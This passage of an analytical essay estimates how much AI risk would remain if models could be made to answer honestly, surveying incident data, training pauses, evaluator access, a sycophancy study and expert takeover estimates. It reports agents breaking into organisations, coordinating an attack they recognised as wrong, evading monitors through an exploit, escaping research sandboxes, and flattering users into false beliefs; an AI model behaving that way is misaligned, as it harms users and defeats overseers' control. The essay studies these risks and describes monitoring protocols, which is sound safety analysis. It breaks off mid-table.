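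Misuse has made up a growing share of reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, which classifies incidents from the same database, covered 1,600 of them when *How is AI harming us?* came out. The initiative reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by people. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, so easily made fakes may explain much of the increase. These figures don't show that large-scale misuse has grown at the same rate.

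The automated sorting seems reasonably accurate on cause and intent. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models' classifications with the agreed judgement of two expert reviewers. Cause, intent and timing were the easiest for the models to classify, but the comparison covered only 10 incidents.

Even an accurate label for an incident may not show what would have prevented it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes Anthropic's three break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. That description is fair and close to Anthropic's own, but it puts Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real, in the same category as Mythos 5, which had convinced itself that its target was not. An honest answer about the target would have been useful from Opus 4.7 but misleading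 from Mythos 5.

### Harms that nobody reports

An incident gets into a database only if somebody notices and reports it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had detected anything. Without Anthropic's review, those break-ins might never have become public. No developer can carry out such a review when a criminal runs an open-weight model on private hardware. The known incidents therefore leave out some misuse and some accidents, and nobody can say which omission is larger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) described some processes for detailed reporting of AI incidents as still underdeveloped.

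Companies also influence what outsiders learn about the incidents they do disclose. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators stand by their conclusions and say the removals hid nothing important beyond what they note in the text. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

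The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, but this increase doesn't necessarily mean that harm is rising. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that some new entries describe events from earlier months. An increase can reflect more incidents, more reporting or the clearing of a backlog.

Counting incidents also gives a fake celebrity video the same weight as an attack on a hospital. Suppose a database held 1,000 incidents that had each done $1 million of damage. A single catastrophe costing $10 trillion would do 10,000 times as much damage as all of them together. If that catastrophe came from misuse, misuse would account for nearly all of the harm, even if 999 of the 1,000 earlier incidents had been accidents. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but the two reviewers in the MIT pilot agreed only modestly on how severe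 the harms were, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An incident that does little damage can still reveal larger risks. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last people will get. It is a warning because the agents were able to organise themselves and were willing to do something they recognised as wrong.

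Slow changes hardly appear in the database. Its categories for people losing their independence to AI, concentrated power, lost jobs and competition between developers belong to two of its seven broad groups. The other five groups account for 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for these two. Reporters and volunteers look for events with a date and a victim. A tax office that replaces a tenth of its staff with AI every year may never produce such an event, even if citizens end up with no influence over it. Evidence of gradual disempowerment would have to come from other sources, such as statistics on tax revenue and official decisions.

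## How developers and users have behaved in practice

Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI twice paused training of its newest models. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. A developer that learned how to get honest answers from its models would face similar decisions about whether to pay for the method and whether to act on an unwelcome answer.

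### What the pauses cost

In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI was responding to the attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while staff did smaller tests. OpenAI also kept many other jobs switched off until it could move them to more secure systems. It said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

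The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August resembles honest elicitation but is cruder. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July, people saw the agents' messages but didn't understand what they meant, so it helps to decide beforehand what a bad answer will trigger.

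This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors, which is one of the few public figures for part of an alignment tax. OpenAI now applies the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. So a leading developer has accepted a noticeable alignment tax without a law requiring it, though only after a public embarrassment and only on part of its computing.

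OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

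In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness of that general kind, an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). With honest elicitation, OpenAI could ask an agent whether it had ever used such an exploit, instead of relying on logs that the agent might have evaded.

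OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, and Anthropic paused some of its own training environments. These decisions show that developers sometimes stop work even while racing each other. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, not counting the longer hold on the largest run. That is about a seventh of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated for the United States. But OpenAI's closest rivals are American, so its own lead was probably much shorter, and the pauses probably used up a larger share of it.

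Still, OpenAI was reacting to things its models had already done, and it could see a way to fix the problem within weeks. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop for a year because a model truthfully predicted that it would become dangerous, when no incident had occurred and a rival was a month behind.

### A promise that proved too expensive

Anthropic had tried to settle that kind of decision in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of "if-then" commitments, under which a model that passed a certain level of capability would require stricter safeguards. The company pledged to stop training a model past the threshold if it couldn't be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One executive gave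 a reason that closely matches Armstrong's race model, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy expressly allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Readers could easily have missed this and thought the commitments were binding.

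In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that one company would struggle to meet alone. It also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show the risk is high, and by the time longer studies finish, more powerful models are out.

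Honest answers from models would shrink that zone of ambiguity. Anthropic could ask a model whether it had held back on a test, and which steps of a dangerous procedure it could explain correctly. Anthropic would still need trials with people, because a model's answers wouldn't show how well an unskilled person could carry out those steps in a laboratory. Less ambiguity would also strengthen the public case for action, which Anthropic says its own uncertainty has weakened.

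Better answers would do much less to make acting on them easier. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. If an honest model revealed that it was dangerous enough to need such protection, Anthropic could not provide it alone. Its only option would be to stop, and it has withdrawn its promise to do so.

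The same policy had more success with cheaper measures. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous content, and it says the costs to the company were reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and some companies built similar filters for biology. This fits ARC's bet that developers will adopt a safety method if it costs them little, but it doesn't show that they would follow the method's advice when doing so is expensive.

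Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with public, non-binding safety goals and a public risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

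### Who gets to question the models

Outside evaluators could make self-reporting less of a problem. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore comply with it by using an auditor who never asks a model any questions.

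In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and committed the company to admitting independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval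 to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

OpenAI announced a narrower version on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its safeguards, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If assessors could get honest answers from the model, they could learn much of this by asking it directly.

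Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right given the published terms.

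Some of these restrictions would matter less if assessors could trust a model's answers. They could ask it what it had done during internal use and depend less on what staff were willing to say, although the model couldn't report management decisions it had no record of. Limits on publication would matter as much as they do now. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused.

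A separate METR investigation shows how much a company may want to withhold. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff to help it judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

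Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. This is a serious reason, and getting honest answers from models would sharpen the conflict between outside checking and secrecy, because a more reliable explanation of how to accelerate AI research would be more useful to rivals as well as to regulators.

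METR's finding also seems at odds with Amodei's call to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though it doesn't quite show that Anthropic ignored him. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the internal data ran from mid-August to late October, so at most about seven weeks of it came after the essay. Amodei had also asked the whole industry to slow down, not Anthropic alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against that policy.

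By late November, Anthropic had kept its pledge to admit evaluators, and OpenAI had kept part of its own pledge. Nobody outside the companies had yet shown that either was developing AI more slowly as a result.

### Developers outside the promises

Even if the leading companies adopted honest elicitation and obeyed every warning, other people would soon have models nearly as capable. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. A company could publish an honest reporter along with a model's weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the reporter.

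The lag still makes adoption by the leading developers valuable. Suppose a closed model truthfully reports in January that it can find a way into most hospital computer systems, and an open-weight model can do the same by May. If the developer tells the hospitals right away, they have four months to repair their software, though the repairs may take longer.

Scher and colleagues show that any binding rule would have to cover developers well behind the leaders. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring above 10^22. They estimate that two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computing as the agreement would allow. Developers also keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit protects less every year. To stop hidden training, the agreement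 would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. A rule that made every developer use honest elicitation would need inspections on a similar scale, unless the method burdened developers so little that none wanted to leave it out.

Existing law requires much less. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. These requirements leave the choice of method to the developer, so a company could presumably comply with a framework that didn't use honest elicitation. That choice would be harder to justify once all its competitors were using the method.

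Lawsuits may put more pressure on developers than these duties do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts treat failing to use a cheap and effective safety method as negligence, developers will have a strong reason to adopt it. But the risk of a lawsuit could also make them warier of asking questions whose answers might embarrass them.

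### Users who prefer agreement

In Davidson's best case for gradual disempowerment, customers choose AI that flatters them over AI that tells them the truth. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence about whether they do. Researchers at Anthropic did the study with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

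The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation might be rated severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

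Severe cases were rare. Claude showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users appeared to have adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. These two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

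About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them, and came back for more.

Truthful answers would change many of these conversations. Users' beliefs were most often at risk because Claude emphatically agreed with what they already thought, and the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. If a user asked whether a colleague was secretly plotting against them, an honest model would usually have to admit that it can't tell.

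In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than average. The researchers also tested a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that trains on customers' approval could therefore make its product less honest. These findings support one premise of Davidson's story, though approval in the moment doesn't show that people would choose a flattering adviser for decisions about their money. These cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether Claude changed or a different mix of people began sending feedback.

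The study provides little evidence about political power because it measures a different kind of loss. It doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values, as with sailors who use GPS and forget how to navigate by the stars. An accountant who loses her job to an AI system and understands what has happened isn't disempowered by this measure. Kulveit and colleagues would count her among the people whose labour no longer gives them leverage. So every rate in the study could fall to zero and gradual disempowerment could still run to completion. Conversely, a man who lets Claude write all his love letters may count as disempowered in the study without losing any influence over his government.

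### Young workers

Employment figures bear more directly on the mechanism that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because people have to lose their place in the economy before they lose the bargaining power that comes with it. Some studies have found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. Displacement could plausibly begin with junior staff, because much of their work is small, well-specified tasks that AI systems do well.

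The fall in junior hiring may be due to higher interest rates rather than AI. Software companies and other employers in exposed fields hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back when borrowing became more expensive, and a company that wants to shrink without dismissing anyone usually stops recruiting beginners. Comparing young and older staff within the same company only partly separates the two causes, because a general slowdown also hits beginners hardest. If interest rates were the main cause, junior hiring should recover as borrowing gets cheaper, but if AI is the cause, the gap between young and older staff should keep widening as the models improve.

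Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would show only that AI had displaced people from certain jobs, which is an early step in the argument. The later steps require that governments depend less on taxing wages and then give less attention to the people who used to earn them. A 24-year-old who can't find work as a programmer can still vote, and if enough people in that position are angry, politicians may give them more attention for a while.

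## Expert estimates of how much risk would remain

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can only guess how likely one is; employment figures and incident reports can't show it. Most of those who publish a guess give one number for all causes combined. A few divide their number by cause, which makes it possible to estimate roughly what share of the risk would remain if models answered honestly.

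### Christiano's 46%

Paul Christiano, one of the authors of ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, divided his number in 2023. He put a 46% chance on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows his guesses as charts and quotes the breakdown:

- AI systems take over (22%). In 15 of these 22 points, the systems that take over are ones humans built. In the other 7, those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that later take over.
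- Most people die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism (9%).
- People ruin the future in some other way during a period of very fast change, for instance by driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments (15%).

The 9 points are mostly misuse and multipolar conflict. The last 15 points would include gradual disempowerment and any dictatorship that somebody used AI to make permanent.

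Honest answers would help most with systems that people build themselves, since those are the ones people can question. If honest answers removed all 15 of those points and nothing else changed, 31 of the 46 points (67%) would remain.

That subtraction is too generous because it assumes that nothing else would go wrong in the futures where takeover is prevented. On these estimates, AI systems built by humans take over in 15 of 100 possible futures, and 31 of the other 85 go wrong in some other way, a rate of 36%. If the 15 takeovers were prevented and those futures went wrong at the same rate, between five and six of them would still end badly. The total risk would then be about 36%, which is 79% of the original 46%.

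Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. A cure for heart disease has the same limitation, because some of the people it saves will die of cancer instead. If T is the total risk beforehand and M is the part that the solution removes, then

remaining share = (T − M) / [T × (1 − M)].

If the solution also prevented takeover by later systems, M would be 22%. Subtraction would then leave 24 of 46 points, or 52%, and the formula would give 67%. An honest AI system could perhaps warn people about a successor it was building if they asked, so honesty might remove some of those 7 points too.

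The formula also assumes that rescued futures are as dangerous as the rest. They may well be more dangerous, since a world where developers were reckless enough to lose control of their systems is probably reckless in other ways. If 60% of the 15 rescued futures went wrong, the remaining share would be 87%. But truthful answers might also help people avoid some of the other dangers, which would lower the share.

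### What the guesses depend on

Christiano warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers. He said to treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his own work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

The remaining share depends less on the overall level of risk than on the balance between causes. If the causes kept the same proportions, removing takeover by human-built systems would leave 76% of the risk at a total of 33%, and 86% at a total of 66%. If the other dangers stay as they are, halving the 15% raises the share to 88%, and doubling it lowers the share to 66%.

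Christiano's figures already allow for the efforts he expected people to make against takeover. If nobody made any effort, he thought the chance that human-built systems would take over was more like 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. Using that 50% as the starting point, the total risk beforehand would be about 68% and the remaining share about 53%.

His 15% also reflects uncertainty about how hard the problem is. For example, he didn't know whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly. In futures where they do, developers get much of the benefit of honest elicitation without extra work, so his 46% already includes some of that benefit.

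Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's guesses gave similar numbers but was more sceptical about catastrophes other than takeover, thinking that the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. If those catastrophes accounted for 8 points instead of 24, removing the 15 points for human-built systems would leave 59% of the risk.

The share of risk that would remain also depends on whether the outcome counted is death or irreversible damage in general. Christiano put a 20% probability on most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. If a solution prevented every takeover, 45% of the risk of death would remain by subtraction, or 58% after allowing for competing risks. Both figures are lower than those for irreversible damage in general, because people can lose their influence or live under a permanent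 dictatorship without dying.

### A survey that divided the risk by cause

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett put a similar question to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible.

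Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In part one, people slowly lose control to systems that pursue measurable goals. In part two, training accidentally teaches many systems to seek influence, and they eventually fail catastrophically. The survey also listed war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war, and "other".

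The median respondent put 50% on the three misaligned-AI scenarios together. The mean answers were about 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for part two and 18% for part one. War and misuse together received about 26%, and "other" received 25%.

If honest elicitation removed all three misaligned-AI scenarios, about 51% of the risk would remain, by subtraction. But part one could equally count as a structural risk, because competition encourages it and nobody plans it. If it is one, and honest elicitation doesn't reduce it, about 68% would remain. The true share is probably between these figures, because truthful answers would prevent much of part one but wouldn't remove the competitive pressure.

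The "other" answers add further uncertainty, because some respondents who chose this option described variations on the misaligned-AI scenarios. If half of "other" belonged with misaligned AI, the 51% would fall to just under 40%, and if all of it did, to 26%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's results are therefore compatible with a figure from about a quarter to about two-thirds, depending on how one sorts the answers.

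These percentages don't yet allow for competing risks. For that, one needs the total risk, which this survey didn't ask about. If m is misaligned AI's fraction of the total risk T, the earlier formula becomes

remaining share = (1 − m) / (1 − mT).

With m at 49% and T at 3%, the share is 52%, close to the 51% that subtraction gives. With T at Christiano's 46%, it is 66%. The correction therefore matters much only to people who think a catastrophe is likely.

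Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Every scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most (69%) said they now found the best-known scenario, "Superintelligence", less likely than when they entered the field. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, so the survey is better evidence that experts disagreed about the causes than of what they would say today.

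### The 2026 Delphi study

In a much larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks.

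For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for business as usual, in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and again for a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the panel's average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant here:

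| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | at least 5% | at least 5% |

Subtracting "AI pursuing its own goals" from the total does not reliably show how much risk would remain under honest elicitation. Without the multi-agent row, the business-as-usual column totals about 73 points, and this subtraction leaves about 56, or 77%. That is close to the 79% from Christiano's guesses, but only by coincidence, so the match doesn't support either figure.

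The risk estimates can't be added together because the categories overlap too much. Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, which would sum to at least 120%. Competitive dynamics is mainly a cause of other risks on the list, since a race can lead somebody to release an unsafe system. If that system then pursued its own goals, the same catastrophe would be counted twice. One expert similarly called multi-agent risks more a catalyst than a separate risk. "Dangerous capabilities", which the panel put at 21.5%, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures. Honest elicitation might remove some of that risk, but nobody can tell how much. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

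The threshold for "catastrophic" is also far below an existential catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion, a million deaths, or the global collapse of democracy would each qualify. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without damaging humanity's prospects. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because estimates of existing damage already exceeded that.

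This can reverse the order of the risks. Suppose misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in the study's sense, and one in 200 such catastrophes is existential. Suppose misaligned AI has a 17% chance, and one in ten is existential. Misuse then contributes 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and misaligned AI 1.7, although misuse has the higher figure in the table. The one in 200 and the one in ten are invented, and other values could make misuse the larger existential risk. Forecasting tournaments show how much a stricter threshold can matter. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 with a threshold of 800 million deaths, though the forecasters were also different people.

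Five years is a short time for gradual disempowerment, which might take decades. The researchers acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security catastrophe than a slow social change. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about. On the panel, 84 listed weapons and cyberattacks among their areas, 80 listed power centralisation and 125 listed AI pursuing its own goals. Each row therefore reflects a partly different group, whose members may be especially worried about their own subject.

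The study is more useful as evidence about which risks would persist. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half and the one for AI pursuing its own goals by nearly half, while those for weapons and power centralisation each fell by about two-fifths. In the experts' view, misuse and concentrated power would therefore make up a larger share of the risk that remained after ordinary safeguards. The differences are modest, though, and the experts may have imagined different safeguards because the survey deliberately left them vague. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, adds that problems such as competition and market concentration "may be difficult to address through guardrails on AI models alone". Getting honest answers from models would be a guardrail of that kind, unless regulators and rivals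 could use it too.

### One number for everything

Most well-known estimates don't separate misaligned AI from other causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. The list also includes Christiano's 46%, but less than half of that comes from AI takeover, so anyone who read the list as a ranking of fears about misaligned AI would place him too high.

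Very pessimistic estimates show why competing risks matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure as over 95%. Someone might put 95% on misaligned takeover alone and agree with Christiano that about 31% of futures without a takeover go wrong in some other way (24 of 78). Simply subtracting the takeover risk from the total would leave less than 2% of the original risk. Allowing for competing risks, solving misalignment would leave 32%, because it would prevent a takeover in 95% of futures, and about 31% of those would still go wrong in some other way.

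Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and their answers varied far more than the models' answers.

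Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, competitive pressure for 10% and organisational failures for 1%, while almost none named malicious use. The most likely cause may account for well under half of the total risk, so this result doesn't show that honest elicitation could remove 88% of it. For example, if every model estimated that loss of control made up 40% of the risk, competitive pressure 30%, malicious use 20% and organisational failures 10%, they would all name loss of control. The competitive pressure option also included companies that automate human labour until people depend on AI, so it covered part of gradual disempowerment.

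There is little reason to treat these answers as independent evidence. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A method that guaranteed honest answers wouldn't change that, because an honest answer would still be a best guess learned mostly from the same experts.

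A better survey would ask each expert how likely AI is to irreversibly damage humanity's future, and how likely that would be if misaligned takeover were impossible. Dividing the second answer by the first would directly give the share of risk that would remain, with competing risks already accounted for.

### When misalignment looks less likely

Some researchers have recently become much less worried about misaligned AI. In January 2026, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is a fairly good baseline for asking how much solving alignment would help. He is more optimistic partly because current models are better aligned than he had expected.

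A drop like this raises the remaining share even if nothing else becomes more dangerous. Dalrymple's figure covers extinction from AI in general, and Transformer doesn't report how he would divide it. Suppose he thought the risk of extinction from AI would be 3% even if misaligned takeover were impossible. That 3% would be about 7% of a 45% total and about 46% of a 6.5% total. Honest elicitation could not remove it in either case, but the most that a solution could remove would fall from 42 percentage points to 3.5.

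A high remaining share of risk can be good news if it comes from a fall in the risk of takeover. It still affects priorities, because the next million dollars might then do more good against coups or biological weapons than against deceptive models.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there is political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. Transformer quotes him calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try". Christiano puts the chance of takeover at 22%. If it were 7% instead, and other catastrophes still occurred in 31% of futures without a takeover, preventing every takeover would leave 86% of the total risk rather than 67%. This calculation combines two people's guesses, so it only illustrates the size of the effect. The political will Greenblatt describes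 would probably also reduce some of the other dangers.

Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Transformer's account gives no breakdown of that figure. Subtracting Greenblatt's 7% from it would not give the risk from everything else, because the two men answered different questions and only Greenblatt's figure assumes a strong political response.

Several researchers quoted in the same article doubt that the good news will last. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Dalrymple also made his revision six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If that attack persuaded people that misalignment was more likely, the share of the risk they think would remain should have fallen, even if they thought misuse was as dangerous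 as before.

### The share under each meaning of "solved"

All the calculations so far assume that a solution removes a whole category of takeover. That assumption fits C, in which misaligned takeover no longer happens, but not A, in which a method merely exists, or B, in which every frontier developer uses it.

A rough comparison needs some invented inputs. This one again starts from Christiano's 22% estimate for takeover and a 31% chance of other catastrophes in futures without a takeover. Under A, the developers who adopt the method are assumed to account for half of the takeover risk. Under B, they are assumed to account for 90%, because developers behind the frontier still create some risk. In both cases, the method is assumed to remove 70% of the risk from developers who use it, since some of them will ignore a bad answer and others will fail at the rest of alignment. Under C, the takeover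 risk is zero.

The other dangers may not stay the same, and they could move in either direction. If AI becomes more dependable, misuse may grow. Say that misuse makes up a third of the other dangers, and that it grows by a quarter under A and by half under B and C. Alternatively, truthful answers may help people catch secret loyalties, spot criminal customers and check treaties. Say that this cuts the other dangers by an eighth under A and by a quarter under B and C. The remaining shares are then:

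| Meaning of "solved" | Other dangers unchanged | Misuse grows | Honest answers reduce other dangers |
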